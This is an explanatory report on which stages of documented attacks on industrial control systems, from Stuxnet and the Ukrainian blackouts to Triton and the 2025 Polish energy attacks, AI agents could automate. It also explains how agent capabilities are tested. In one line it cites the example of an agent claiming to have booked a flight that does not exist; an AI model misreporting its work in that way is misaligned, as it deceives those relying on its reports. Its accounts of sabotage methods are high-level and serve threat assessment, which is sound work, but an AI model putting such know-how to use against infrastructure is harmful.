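# Which stages of past attacks on industrial control systems could AI agents automate?

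## Industrial control systems and the stages of an attack

An industrial control system (ICS) consists of the computers, controllers and networks that run a physical process such as a power grid, a bottling line or a waterworks. It is a type of operational technology (OT), the equipment and software that monitor or control physical machinery, as distinct from the information technology (IT) used in an ordinary office. Many intrusions into these systems involved only spying, but a few caused physical damage or cut off a service. The Stuxnet malware reportedly destroyed uranium centrifuges in Iran, and other attacks blacked out parts of Ukraine.

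Those attacks took skilled people, and some took years. AI agents are language models that use tools and take many steps towards a goal with little human direction. They now do a good deal of skilled computer work. How much of an attack on a plant they could take over depends on the stage. Finding a way into a network and working out how a machine will respond to a command require different knowledge, and often different people.

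### A tank, a pump and a controller

A control system might keep the water in a town's tank near a chosen level as a pump fills the tank and the town drains it. A sensor measures the level, and a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer, compares the measurement with the target, or "set point", and switches the pump on or off. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, calls this a control loop, consisting of a sensor, a controller and an actuator (the part that acts on the process, here the pump). Industrial control loops repeat at intervals from milliseconds to minutes, and the set point of one loop may depend on the state of another.

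An operator monitors the tank on a screen called the human-machine interface, which shows the water level and its history and lets the operator change the set point. Engineers write the PLC's program on a separate computer, the engineering workstation, and a database called the historian stores old readings. The operator usually sees only the reading, not the water itself. The reading passes through a sensor, a controller and a network before it reaches the screen, and it can be wrong if any of them is faulty or compromised.

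If the level sensor sticks and the pump keeps running, a second switch near the brim, wired separately, can cut the pump's power whatever the PLC does. This switch is a very small safety system, meaning separate equipment that brings a process to a safe state when the process leaves its permitted limits. Safety systems matter far more in refineries, chemical works and nuclear plants. Engineers traditionally kept them physically separate from the ordinary controls, though NIST notes that some modern designs let the two communicate.

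A utility with forty tanks supervises them from a control centre instead of posting an operator at each. The centre collects readings from the remote sites at set intervals (NIST's examples are five seconds and sixty seconds) and sends out new set points, while the PLC at each site runs its own control loop. Managers in the head office also want the production figures, and maintenance staff want to diagnose faults remotely. OT used to run on specialised hardware with its own protocols, isolated from other systems. Cheap standard networking has replaced much of that and removed much of the isolation.

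Engineers often draw an industrial site's networks as a stack of layers called the Purdue model. From bottom to top, the layers are sensors and actuators, controllers, operator screens and plant servers, a buffer zone, and the office network. An intruder who starts with an office worker's email has to work down through all of these layers.

### Four kinds of work

An attack meant to have a physical effect involves up to four kinds of work, called stages here, though they need not come in order.

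*Reconnaissance* is learning what a network contains and how the connected plant works. For the tank, that means listing the computers and controllers and learning what the tank supplies and how quickly it fills. *Exploitation* is using a flaw, a stolen credential or an open connection to gain access or control. *Payload engineering* is designing and testing the part of an attack that produces the physical effect.

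*Concealment* means hiding an intrusion from security staff, or hiding the true state of the process from its operators. Security staff look at logins and network traffic, while operators look at levels and pressures, so an attack hidden from one group may still be visible to the other.

### The two-part kill chain

In 2011, Eric Hutchins, Michael Cloppert and Rohan Amin of the defence company Lockheed Martin adapted a military idea into the Cyber Kill Chain, an ordered list of the phases of a network intrusion. In *The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain*, a paper for the training organisation SANS, Assante and Lee (2015) judged that list a good foundation but not directly applicable to attacks tailored to industrial systems, and proposed a version with two parts.

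The first part looks like ordinary espionage. In Planning, the attackers research the target, and in Preparation, they choose a way in and get what they need to use it. They enter during Cyber Intrusion. In Management and Enablement, they set up channels for controlling the systems they have entered, often more than one in case defenders find the first. The last phase, called Sustainment, Entrenchment, Development, and Execution, includes moving around the network, collecting data and cleaning up traces.

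The second part is specific to industrial targets. In Attack Development and Tuning, the attackers build a capability for one particular installation, normally using stolen data and working away from the victim. In Validation, they test it on similar or identically configured equipment. Finally, in the ICS Attack, they deliver the capability and run it. Months or years may separate the two parts, because development and testing are slow.

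Assante and Lee apply the scheme to two cases. Havex, a spying campaign that gathered data from thousands of industrial sites over at least three years, completed the first part, and they knew of no evidence that its operators began the second. Stuxnet completed both parts but reached far fewer sites, which suggests that an intrusion's physical danger shouldn't be judged by how widely it spreads.

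The other common reference is ATT&CK for ICS, a catalogue of attackers' methods that MITRE (2020), a US non-profit research organisation, released as a companion to its catalogue for office networks. It groups techniques under twelve "tactics", the immediate goals an attacker may have. According to *Threat-based Security Controls to Protect Industrial Control Systems* (2025), the catalogue focuses on levels 0 to 2 of the Purdue model, the layers nearest the machinery. The four stages fit the two schemes roughly as follows.

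| Stage | ICS Cyber Kill Chain | ATT&CK for ICS |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Planning; data collection inside the network, late in the first part | Discovery, Collection |
| Exploitation | Preparation, Cyber Intrusion, Management and Enablement; movement between systems | Initial Access, Execution, Persistence, Privilege Escalation, Lateral Movement, Command and Control |
| Payload engineering | Attack Development and Tuning, Validation; the product runs in the ICS Attack phase | No tactic for design and testing; the results fall under Impair Process Control, Inhibit Response Function and Impact |
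| Concealment | No phase of its own; trace-cleaning in the first part, false readings for operators in the last phase | Evasion, and in part Inhibit Response Function |

The third row has a gap because MITRE defines most ATT&CK tactics by what an adversary is trying to do in or to the victim's environment, and payload design mostly happens elsewhere. The omission matters little to defenders, but it makes it much harder to judge what expertise an attack took, since months of engineering may be recorded only as the final effect.

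### Why access is not yet an effect

In *What You Always Wanted and Now Can* (2015), Marina Krotofil and Jason Larsen, who research attacks on physical processes, wrote that "breaking into the system is not the same as breaking the system". They complained that people who hack control systems too often stop once they have broken in.

An attacker who controls the PLC can switch the pump off. But if the tank is full, the town may not notice for hours, and by then an operator may have started the pump by hand. Besides the password, an attacker who wants a particular result at a particular time needs to know how the process behaves, what the safety system will do and how the staff are likely to react.

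How much of this an attacker needs depends on the attacker's goal. Assante and Lee rate simply disrupting a control system as much easier than manipulating the process in a designed way or keeping the option of attacking again. They also sort the possible effects into loss, denial and manipulation of the operators' view of the plant, their control over it, or its safety functions. They argue that even crude effects need some testing, and that an attacker may have to buy the physical equipment to test the serious ones. Governments could in principle detect such purchases.

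Kaspersky's *Hacking a chemical plant*, the security company's account of a later talk by Krotofil and Larsen, likewise says that an attacker who has taken over the network still needs a good chemist, and either a plant to experiment on or a software model of one. TechTarget's *ICS kill chain*, an extract from a textbook by the industrial security specialist Pascal Ackerman, describes simulating a victim's whole installation as highly complex and time-consuming.

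Industrial equipment can be delicate, and Assante and Lee warn that an intruder who is merely looking around may knock out communications that the plant depends on. Access alone can therefore do harm, but it does not let the attacker choose an effect and reliably produce it.

All of these judgements come from people who had human attackers in mind, and the central ones date from 2015. They establish that attackers need process knowledge and rehearsal as well as access, but not that either is still as scarce as it was then. AI might affect how scarce they are.

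### Where stage models mislead

Real attacks are less orderly than any of these diagrams. A teaching page from Portland State University's *Adversary Models* criticizes the original kill chain for being linear, which leaves out attackers who return to earlier stages or do several things at once, and for not accounting for insiders, who need no delivery step. Stuxnet repeated its exploit and install phases on one machine after another. Attackers also resume reconnaissance after exploitation, because much of the information they want about a plant is found inside it.

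According to Assante and Lee, an attacker can skip the whole first part of an attack if a plant's control equipment can be reached directly from the internet, or if the attacker has already obtained the necessary information from a supplier's network. Some later attacks took such shortcuts.

The models also disagree on the order of the stages. In 2022 the US National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published an advisory, announced in NSA's *How Cyber Actors Compromise OT/ICS and How to Defend Against It* (2022), on the steps that attackers have commonly followed. According to ExecutiveGov (2022), a news site covering the US government, the advisory's sequence starts with choosing a target and an intended effect, then moves to gathering intelligence and developing tools, and then to initial access. Assante and Lee put the development of the physical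 attack after the intrusion. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes ATT&CK tactics as unordered and adds that a single intrusion may not include them all.

The models also rest on limited evidence. ATT&CK draws mainly on public reporting, which is scarce for industrial systems. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the October 2026 edition lists 57 campaigns in its catalogue for office networks and ten in its catalogue for industrial systems. Assante and Lee concede that plant owners historically had poor visibility into their own networks and little forensic data after a break-in. Investigators have to infer the stages that defenders can't see, especially early reconnaissance and payload engineering.

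The kill chain is still used, and Niskin (2025) builds a defence for small plants around it in *Webs of Deception*. For comparing human work with machine work, the stages are much more useful as a list of tasks than as a timetable.

### How people test AI agents

A *capability evaluation* is a controlled test of what an AI system can do. An agent consists of a model and a *harness*, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the company that makes the Claude models, points out that a test of "an agent" is always a test of both together. The same model may therefore score differently in a better harness, and a low score may reflect the harness. (The guide also speaks of an "evaluation harness", which is the separate machinery that runs the test and grades it.)

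Agents vary from one attempt to the next, so testers run several trials and have to decide what counts as success. Anthropic distinguishes two measures. One, written pass@k, is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds; the other, pass^k, is the chance that all of them do. If an agent succeeds three times in four and its attempts are independent, then over three attempts

pass@3 = 1 − 0.25³ ≈ 98%, while pass^3 = 0.75³ ≈ 42%.

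The first figure applies to an attacker who can fail unnoticed and try again. The chance of succeeding on the first attempt matters more in a running plant, where a failed attempt may trip an alarm or stop the process.

The guide's advice to grade the outcome rather than the agent's account of it also applies to tests of hacking. For example, an agent may report that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. According to the guide, when a leading model scores zero over many attempts, the task is usually broken, so a zero on a hacking test is weak evidence that the model lacks the skill.

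One standard security test is the *capture-the-flag task*, a puzzle in which the solver breaks into a deliberately flawed program or machine to find a hidden piece of text, the "flag". Most of these tasks isolate one skill. Another standard test is the *cyber range*, a simulated network in which an attack of many steps can run safely. A range is a better test of whether an agent can combine skills, because early mistakes affect later steps. It can test an attack's physical effects only if the network is connected to a physical process, real or simulated.

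*Uplift* is how much AI improves what a person can do. Measuring it requires comparing people who have the AI with people who don't. An agent's score when working alone can't replace that comparison, because an agent may save an expert weeks even if it can't finish the whole task, and may add nothing if the person could already do the work it completes.

### Three questions for each stage

For each stage of a past attack, we first need to establish what the attackers did, as far as investigators could tell, and then what expertise it took. That expertise may be knowledge of computers, of a particular make of controller, or of the plant's chemistry or electrical engineering. Public reports seldom describe the attackers' staff, so we usually have to infer their expertise from what the attackers built.

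The last question is whether any public test of AI agents measures the same work. A high score on capture-the-flag puzzles is some evidence of skill at exploitation, but it would take a different test to show that an agent could predict how a tank or turbine will behave when someone changes its instructions.

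## Four documented intrusions, stage by stage

Investigators have published enough about four intrusions to trace each from entry to effect. Stuxnet targeted centrifuges in Iran, two attacks a year apart blacked out parts of Ukraine, and the Triton malware got into the safety system of a Saudi petrochemical plant. The amount and type of evidence vary. Analysts of Stuxnet had the malware but almost nothing from inside the plant. Investigators of the first Ukrainian blackout relied heavily on interviews with power company staff, while those studying the second had the malware and some of the victim's logs. Public knowledge of Triton comes mainly from the security firm FireEye, whose Mandiant unit responded to the incident, and from a US indictment.

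The figures in circulation for the number of attackers, their spending and their test sites are analysts' estimates, and some of the analysts said so at the time.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet targeted the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran, where thousands of gas centrifuges (tall rotors spinning at very high speed) concentrate the form of uranium that reactors and bombs use. VirusBlokAda, a Belarusian antivirus company, reported the malware in June 2010. By late September, Stuxnet had infected about 100,000 computers, some 60% of them in Iran, according to the *Stuxnet Dossier*, a technical study by the American security company Symantec.

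The campaign used two quite different payloads, which the control-system consultant Ralph Langner describes in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013). The early one interfered with the equipment protecting the centrifuges to raise the gas pressure inside them. The later one was much simpler and changed their speed. Langner dates the switch to 2009. The early version is older than investigators first thought. McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues found in *Stuxnet 0.5* that it was in circulation by November 2007 and may have been in development as early as November 2005.

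The attackers knew the plant in detail. Symantec reasoned that they must have had its design documents before they wrote the payload, because engineers configure each PLC differently, and suggested that an insider or earlier malware had stolen them. Langner thinks documents and network data would not have been enough, because the early payload depended on the behaviour of an unusual protection system. Iran's engineers had improvised it to keep the plant running while centrifuges constantly broke down. Langner suspects that the knowledge came from people who were already supplying the Iranian programme with doctored equipment to sabotage it. Nobody has confirmed this, but it would explain how the attackers understood a system that existed only in Iran.

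The attackers first needed someone to install the early version on an engineer's computer or hand over a USB stick with an infected file. The later version spread by itself through local networks and on USB sticks, using four Windows flaws that Microsoft had not yet patched. It also carried digital certificates from two technology companies, which made it look like legitimate software. The two companies were physically close together, so Symantec thought a thief might have walked into both. Symantec traced 12,000 infections back to ten initial ones, at five organisations that all had a presence in Iran. Langner believes that contractors then unknowingly carried the malware into Natanz.

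The attackers needed no unknown flaws in the controllers because they could use legitimate product features. Finding flaws in Windows and knowing what an industrial controller will permit are different skills, and Langner thinks different groups made the two versions. The first could have come from a small group of control-system specialists. The second looks to him like the work of a much larger security organisation with a stock of Windows flaws.

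Symantec and Langner both infer from the complexity of the payload that the attackers had a test facility, but neither cites a sighting of one. Symantec thought that the attackers would have needed a copy of the plant's control equipment. Langner argues that they must also have had a group of working centrifuges running on real uranium gas, because the same manipulations affect empty machines differently. Langner's argument is more persuasive, because code this intricate would probably not have worked untested, and a copy of the controllers alone could not have shown what would happen to a rotor.

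Much of the effort behind Stuxnet went into hiding it. It concealed its files on Windows computers and its changes to the controllers. The early payload also replaced the plant's readings with recorded normal ones, which Langner points out many reports wrongly attribute to the later payload. The attackers meant the damage to look like more of the reliability problems the plant already had. Langner estimates that well over half of the development cost went on concealment, but gives no accounts or budgets to support the figure.

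Writers often repeat Symantec's estimate that Stuxnet took six months and five to ten core developers, besides testers and managers. Symantec introduced the scenario containing these numbers as "only speculation", and wrote it before its researchers had found the early version, when the oldest known sample dated from June 2009. Six months is too short for a campaign that ran for at least two and a half years before its discovery, and possibly for more than four. The kinds of specialists needed are more certain than their number: people who understood centrifuges, controller programmers, Windows specialists, and agents or thieves who could obtain documents and certificates.

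How much damage Stuxnet did is still disputed. Langner estimates that it set Iran back by two years, but concedes that nobody knows how many controllers it reached and that the problems in inspectors' reports from 2009 could have had another cause. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, the effect is hard to see because up to a tenth of these centrifuges failed every year anyway, the plant's design allowed quick replacement, and production of enriched uranium rose in the winter of 2009–10. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Net Politics Book Review*, on the journalist Kim Zetter's history of Stuxnet, argues that if the malware did little and a successor would be hard to build, it looks more like another tool for powerful states than a revolution in warfare.

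Langner argues that the attackers wanted slow attrition. Iran had about 5,000 spare centrifuges in the summer of 2010 and 4,000 in use, so wrecking every machine at once would not have ended the programme. His argument is reasonable, but a weapon meant to do little damage is hard to tell from one that worked badly. Langner also warns against assuming that any physical attack would cost as much as Stuxnet, because so much of the money went on secrecy and on copying a secret plant.

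### Ukraine, December 2015

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, intruders cut off power to about 225,000 customers of three regional electricity distributors in Ukraine. These attacks were the first publicly acknowledged cyberattacks to cause power outages, according to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), a joint study by the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre (E-ISAC) and the training organisation SANS. The outages lasted several hours and had a small effect nationally, but the companies were still operating their networks under constraints two months later.

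Even simple facts about the day are uncertain. One of the three companies reported losing 30 substations for three hours, but the published total for all three was 27, which E-ISAC and SANS think is too low. ICS-CERT's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016) records what a US government team sent to Ukraine learned from staff at six organisations. The team could not independently review the technical evidence, so its account is stronger on what operators saw than on what happened inside the computers.

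The intruders appear to have been inside for more than six months, and the E-ISAC and SANS timeline starts in March 2015, nine months before the blackout. In that time they had to learn the systems of three companies, each with different grid-management software. E-ISAC and SANS rate this long reconnaissance as the attackers' strongest capability, ahead of their tools and expertise. Direct evidence of it is thin. Nobody observed any reconnaissance before the first emails arrived, and E-ISAC and SANS write in one place that there is too little information to tell whether the attackers then took data out, and in another that they did. The attack itself is better evidence, because the attackers hit all three companies within 30 minutes of each other, which they could hardly have done without knowing the networks.

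The attackers emailed employees Office documents that asked them to allow an embedded program to run. They then used stolen passwords and the companies' own remote connections to reach the control networks. E-ISAC and SANS saw no exploit code (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) anywhere in the incident.

Several people working remotely caused the blackout itself, also without custom malware, by opening circuit breakers through the software that the companies' dispatchers normally used. The attackers' custom engineering was meant to slow the recovery. They had written firmware, a device's built-in software, that permanently disabled communications equipment at substations. They also erased computers, arranged for backup power supplies to switch off, and flooded one company's call centre with thousands of calls.

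E-ISAC and SANS have "high confidence" that the attackers tested these capabilities beforehand, and think it likely that they had suitable equipment of their own. The same firmware went out to several sites in quick succession, so somebody had certainly prepared it in advance. The claim that the attackers tested it all rests on how unlikely it is that everything worked by luck, and it is also an inference that they had their own equipment.

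The attack required intruders with ordinary network skills, at least one firmware programmer, people who had learned to use each company's grid software, and someone to coordinate them. Operators' screens are designed to make opening a breaker easy, so this part of the attack required much less knowledge of electrical engineering than Stuxnet did of nuclear engineering. Neither investigation gives a team size. ICS-CERT's phrase "multiple external humans" covers only the people at the controls that afternoon, not those who had prepared the attack.

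Until then the attackers had stayed hidden mainly by logging in as authorised users. During the attack they deleted some logs, but they did not try to convince the dispatchers that the grid was operating normally, and they locked them out of their workstations. Analysts first thought the flood of phone calls was meant to hide the extent of the outage, but E-ISAC and SANS later thought it more likely that the attackers just wanted to frustrate customers.

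The investigators disagree somewhat about the role of BlackEnergy, malware found at all three companies. ICS-CERT did not know whether it had played any part. Three weeks later, E-ISAC and SANS treated it as the attackers' first foothold but stressed that it could not have caused the outage. Ukrainian officials quickly blamed Russian security services, while E-ISAC and SANS deliberately did not address who was responsible. It is also unclear why the attackers picked these three companies.

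### Ukraine, December 2016

Shortly before midnight on 17 December 2016, a transmission substation in Kyiv lost power. Part of the city went without electricity for an hour, according to the Slovak security company ESET. The grid operator, Ukrenergo, switched to manual operation and began restoring supply within half an hour. Software operated the breakers this time, so the attack interested specialists more than the previous year's, though far fewer people probably noticed it.

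ESET named the malware Industroyer, and the American industrial security company Dragos called it CrashOverride. *Anatomy of an attack* (Joe Slowik, 2018), written at Dragos, identifies it as the first publicly known malware designed to affect the operation of a power grid. Attackers had worked the controls by hand in 2015, but in 2016 they placed the malware on suitable computers and it acted at a preset time.

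Slowik worked from previously unpublished logs and forensic data, and could date the intrusion better than investigators of the other three cases. It may have begun with phishing emails in January 2016, weeks after the first blackout. The attackers had established themselves in the office network by October at the latest, and they entered the control network in early December. They spent between two and eleven months inside the company, but only about two and a half weeks in the control network. It is not clear how they crossed from one network to the other.

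The logs are also missing much of the reconnaissance, so Slowik infers it from the attackers' later actions. They went straight to machines of interest, which suggests that they had already mapped the network. They also had to find out what equipment the substation used, because the malware would work only with the right module for that equipment.

The intrusion looked routine to a defender. Slowik writes that its methods "would immediately be recognizable even to a junior penetration tester", someone new to the job of breaking into companies' networks at the companies' request. The attackers relied on stolen passwords and common administrative tools. They also had a custom-made backdoor, but Slowik found no sign that they had needed it to deliver the payload.

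The payload, by contrast, appears to have required specialist knowledge. *Win32/Industroyer* (Cherepanov, 2017), the first detailed analysis of the malware, concludes that its developers knew industrial control systems and power companies' communication standards in depth. The malware supported four of those standards. Cherepanov, a researcher at ESET, thought it very unlikely that anyone could have written and tested it without access to the specialised equipment used at the target. The test facility is again an inference, but a modest one, since a laboratory with some substation equipment is much easier to imagine than a hall of working centrifuges.

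The attackers may also have divided the work between teams. Dragos calls the group behind the attack Electrum and links it to Sandworm, which Dragos holds responsible for the 2015 blackout. Slowik suggests, based on confidential information that outsiders cannot check, that Electrum may once have been Sandworm's development team for industrial systems. If so, specialists attached to a larger hacking operation wrote the grid software, which would fit the contrast between the routine break-in and the unusual payload.

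As in 2015, the intruders avoided notice mainly by using genuine accounts. They had little chance of hiding the blackout once it began, and the malware then damaged computers to hinder the recovery.

Investigators have changed their minds about this attack more than once. When Cherepanov published in June 2017, nobody had confirmed that Industroyer caused the outage. Dragos' *CRASHOVERRIDE*, published at the same time, stated that it had. Slowik later found the attack's direct effects "rather unimpressive" compared with what the malware might have done. In a 2019 reassessment, Dragos argued that the attackers meant the blackout only as a first step. On this reading, they also tried and failed to disable equipment that protects the grid, possibly with the final aim of physical destruction.

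The attempt on the protective equipment is well established, because Cherepanov found the tool for it in 2017. The larger plan is Dragos's reconstruction of the attackers' thinking. CCDCOE's *Industroyer*, a case summary from a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia, describes the attackers' real purpose as unclear. If Dragos is right, the group must have included or consulted someone who understood grid protection, a specialism within electrical engineering. Because the tool failed, it is decent evidence that the attackers had this aim but much weaker evidence that they had the skill to achieve it.

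### Triton, 2017

The Triton attackers targeted a plant's safety system. CCDCOE's *Triton (2017)* lists the attack as the first on such equipment. FireEye's December 2017 report identifies the victim only as a "critical infrastructure organization". SiliconANGLE's *Russian government employees indicted for hacking critical infrastructure* (2022) places the attack at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, while Vasquez (2022), in *U.S. indicts elite Russian hackers for energy blitz*, calls the Saudi site a refinery. US prosecutors also call it a refinery but don't name the country.

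The attack ended in two emergency shutdowns. According to the FireEye account in CircleID's *Triton Cyberattack Causes Disruption to Critical Infrastructure* (2017), the attacker gained remote access to the safety system's engineering workstation and tried to reprogram the system's controllers. The safety system shut the process down, which led the owner to investigate and discover the malware.

In a passage that Security Affairs quotes, FireEye assessed "with moderate confidence" that the attackers were developing the ability to cause physical damage and had stopped the plant inadvertently. The attack therefore fell well short of its apparent aim, and exactly what they intended to damage is not publicly known.

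In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, prosecutors allege that Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at a research institute affiliated with the Russian defence ministry, broke into the refinery's systems with co-conspirators between May and September 2017. They say the malware was meant to disable the safety system so that the group could damage the refinery and injure people nearby. The defendants are presumed innocent, and no court has tested the allegations.

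CERT-EU (2019), the computer emergency team of the EU's institutions, reports in a memo that the Triton group was present for almost a year before it reached a safety workstation. The memo appears to describe a second site, which FireEye disclosed in April 2019, and not the Saudi plant. CERT-EU adds that attacks of this kind often take years. The only dates for the Saudi plant come from prosecutors. They span five months and don't show when the preparation started.

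Reconnaissance and exploitation are the least documented stages of this intrusion. The attackers must have learned which make of safety controller the plant used and which computer could reach it. Outsiders cannot easily judge how difficult these stages were.

The payload reveals more about its developers. They built a framework for communicating with one manufacturer's safety controllers, which very few people outside that manufacturer and its customers would have had reason to study. They presumably had such a controller to practise on, though this is a guess. FireEye inferred that a state was behind the attack, and IBTimes UK's *What is Triton?* quotes its reasons: the choice of target, the attackers' persistence, the lack of any clear way to make money, and the technical resources the framework required. The indictment is consistent with this, since the institute said its work included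 research on threats to critical infrastructure, supposedly for defence.

It is much less clear whether the group had a chemical engineer, whom it would have needed to cause a chosen kind of damage. FireEye describes a capability still in development, so the group may not have reached that stage. The size of the team is equally unclear. SiliconANGLE mentions two co-conspirators, but the Justice Department's summary does not give that number, and the number of people prosecutors can charge need not match the number who did the work.

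Prosecutors say the malware was supposed to let the plant run unsafely while everything seemed normal. If it had worked, it would have deceived the staff about the one system they depend on when other things go wrong, but the shutdowns exposed it.

According to the indictment, between February and July 2018 the group researched similar refineries in the United States and tried unsuccessfully to break into the company that owned them. What it had learned about safety controllers did not help it get through another company's defences, and it had to start again with the ordinary steps of an intrusion.

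### Expertise at each stage

The time attackers spent inside a network is not a reliable measure of how much work they did. In Kyiv, the intruders were busy in the control network on 1 December 2016, did little that the logs recorded until 12 December, and struck on the 17th. They may have been working elsewhere in between, or waiting for a date. The nine months of the 2015 attack could include similar pauses. None of the four cases supports an estimate in working hours, so any claim that a machine could do the job in a certain fraction of the time lacks a firm baseline.

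The kinds of knowledge the attackers used are easier to establish, because they left traces in what the attackers built and did. The table lists the expertise at each stage that a competent network intruder would probably have lacked. Entries marked "Inferred" rest on an analyst's reasoning or the logic of the attack rather than direct evidence.

| Case | Reconnaissance | Exploitation | Payload engineering | Concealment |
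|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet (discovered 2010) | Uranium enrichment and the plant's improvised protection system; agents or insiders to supply documents (inferred) | Unpatched Windows flaws; stolen certificates; a route into an isolated plant through contractors (inferred) | Controller programming combined with centrifuge engineering; tests on working centrifuges (inferred) | Believable false readings; damage that looked like poor reliability |
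| Ukraine, 2015 | Three different grid management systems; patience mattered more than rare knowledge (inferred) | Nothing scarce: phishing and stolen passwords | Firmware for substation communications equipment; practice with dispatchers' software and a test set-up (inferred) | Nothing scarce: the attackers logged in as authorised users |
| Ukraine, 2016 | Which equipment and communication standards the substation used (inferred) | Nothing scarce: standard methods | Software for four power-industry communication standards; substation equipment for testing (inferred); grid protection, if Dragos is right about the aim (inferred) | Nothing scarce: genuine accounts and common tools |
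| Triton, 2017 | The make and layout of the safety system (inferred); knowledge of the chemical process not shown | Access to the safety workstation; difficulty unclear | One manufacturer's safety controllers in detail; a controller to practise on (inferred) | A disabled safety system that still appeared normal (alleged) |

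## Later attacks that needed fewer stages

The four intrusions above are the best documented, but they aren't typical of later attacks. Since 2022, attackers have interrupted electricity, heating and water services with much less custom engineering, largely by using software, passwords and connections already present at the victim's site. If attackers can skip the work that takes rare expertise, it matters less whether an AI agent could do it.

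### A Ukrainian substation, October 2022

On 10 October 2022, hackers cut the power at a Ukrainian substation as Russian missiles struck infrastructure across the country. The outage lasted less than a day, according to SC Media. After the security firm Mandiant investigated, *Sandworm Disrupts Power in Ukraine Using a Novel Attack Against Operational Technology* (Proska, Wolfram and colleagues, 2023) attributed the attack to Sandworm, a group it describes as working for Russian military intelligence. Dragos holds the same group responsible for the 2015 blackout.

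Sandworm ran a program that came with the victim's own control software, instead of using grid malware like Industroyer. It probably used the program to open circuit breakers, though Mandiant never recovered the commands. Security specialists call using a victim's own tools "living off the land". The victim's control system could already communicate with the substation, so Sandworm, unlike Industroyer's developers, didn't have to write software for that. Payload engineering was therefore short, but someone still had to learn the product's command language and decide what to do with it.

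Proska and colleagues think Sandworm may have developed this part in as little as two months, based on the gap between its likely first access to the control system and the date on one of its files. The whole intrusion took at least four months, and nobody knows how it began. Neither figure is a good guide to how long a newcomer would need, since the group had been attacking Ukrainian targets for years.

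The attackers concealed their activity inconsistently. They removed some traces from the control system, and two days after the outage they released a wiper, malware that destroys data, on the office network but not on the control system, where it would have destroyed more evidence. Mandiant suggests that different people or teams may have failed to coordinate.

### Heating in Lviv, January 2024

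In January 2024, part of the Ukrainian city of Lviv lost heating and hot water in sub-zero weather. That April, the security company Dragos discovered the malware responsible and named it FrostyGoop. CyberScoop reported that Dragos linked the malware to the outage using information from Ukraine's security service.

The scale of the outage is uncertain. Dragos reported that more than 600 apartment buildings lost heat for two days. The security service told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that the attack affected more than 600 households and that the utility dealt with it quickly. An apartment building holds many households, so Dragos's account may describe a far larger outage.

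According to MITRE's *FrostyGoop Incident* (2024), the attackers probably got in through a service exposed to the internet, and then sent the heating controllers legitimate commands in a common industrial protocol. The SANS Institute explains that the controllers malfunctioned and took inaccurate measurements, and the heat went off. The attackers had purpose-built malware, but the protocol is an openly published standard, far more widely known than the one Triton's developers had to learn.

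The attackers achieved much of their concealment without extra work, because the malware apparently ran on their own computer, where the utility's antivirus software could not detect it. "You may potentially never see it in the environment, only its effects," a Dragos analyst said in *How Russia-Linked Malware Cut Heat to 600 Ukrainian Buildings in Deep Winter* (2024).

The attackers' preparation time is poorly documented. *Russia-Linked Malware Disrupts Heating for 600 Ukrainian Buildings*, from the news aggregator Particle.news, dates their first access to months before the outage, but that doesn't show what they did in between. The link to Russia is only suspected. MITRE records connections to internet addresses in Moscow, but this is weak evidence because attackers often route traffic through other people's machines.

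### Polish energy sites, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms, attackers hit at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a combined heat and power plant that supplies nearly half a million customers. CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, described these attacks a month later in its *Energy Sector Incident Report*. In August 2026, its *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* disclosed another attack, on a smaller heat and power plant serving about 50,000 residents. The sites differed so much in preparation and outcome that they are better treated separately.

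At the wind and solar farms, much of the equipment still had its default passwords. The attackers logged in and disabled devices by corrupting their firmware, deleting their files or resetting them. Grid companies lost contact with the sites and could no longer control them remotely, but the farms kept generating. The attackers needed hardly any payload engineering because they only disabled devices. Part of the attack was automated. Within a site, the attackers' tools worked through devices in order of network address and stopped if an attempt failed.

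CERT Polska thinks the attackers had enough access to put generation at risk, but losing all 30 sites would not have destabilised the Polish grid.

The attack on the large heat and power plant had the longest preparation and no reported physical effect. Suspicious activity there dates back to March 2025, nine months before the attack, and the intruders took a particular interest in industrial automation. CERT Polska couldn't confirm that the same group was behind the activity in the spring and at the end of the year. The attack used a wiper aimed at the organisation's computers, and security software blocked it. The wiper used against the manufacturing company was a different one, a script that CERT Polska believes was mostly written by a large language model. This is direct evidence that AI was used in the operation, though for a task many programmers could do.

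The attackers reached the smaller plant from a wind farm they had already broken into. They used a private mobile network, through which the grid company communicated with remote sites, to get to a controller at the plant that still had its factory password. They explored the plant's network between 18 and 25 December. On 29 December they stopped several controllers and locked them with new passwords, which shut down a steam turbine and the plant's water treatment. Staff began restoring the equipment about half an hour later, while the attackers were still in the network, and customers did not lose heat or electricity. An attempt on some other equipment failed, most likely because the attackers' reconnaissance was incomplete, according to CERT Polska.

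The attackers covered their tracks by wrecking the controller they had used as a gateway and resetting devices along their route. They also had some luck, because maintenance was under way and the operators at first blamed a contractor's mistake, according to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*. The plant reported the shutdown for information only, and CERT Polska investigated because it knew about the other attacks that day. Simple attacks on single sites may well be more common than the public record suggests, if others have been mistaken for faults.

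In July 2026 the United Kingdom and the European Union formally attributed the Polish attacks to Centre 16 of Russia's Federal Security Service, the FSB, according to The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack*. In its follow-up, CERT Polska did not attribute the attack on the smaller plant, but its account of the route ties that attack closely to the others.

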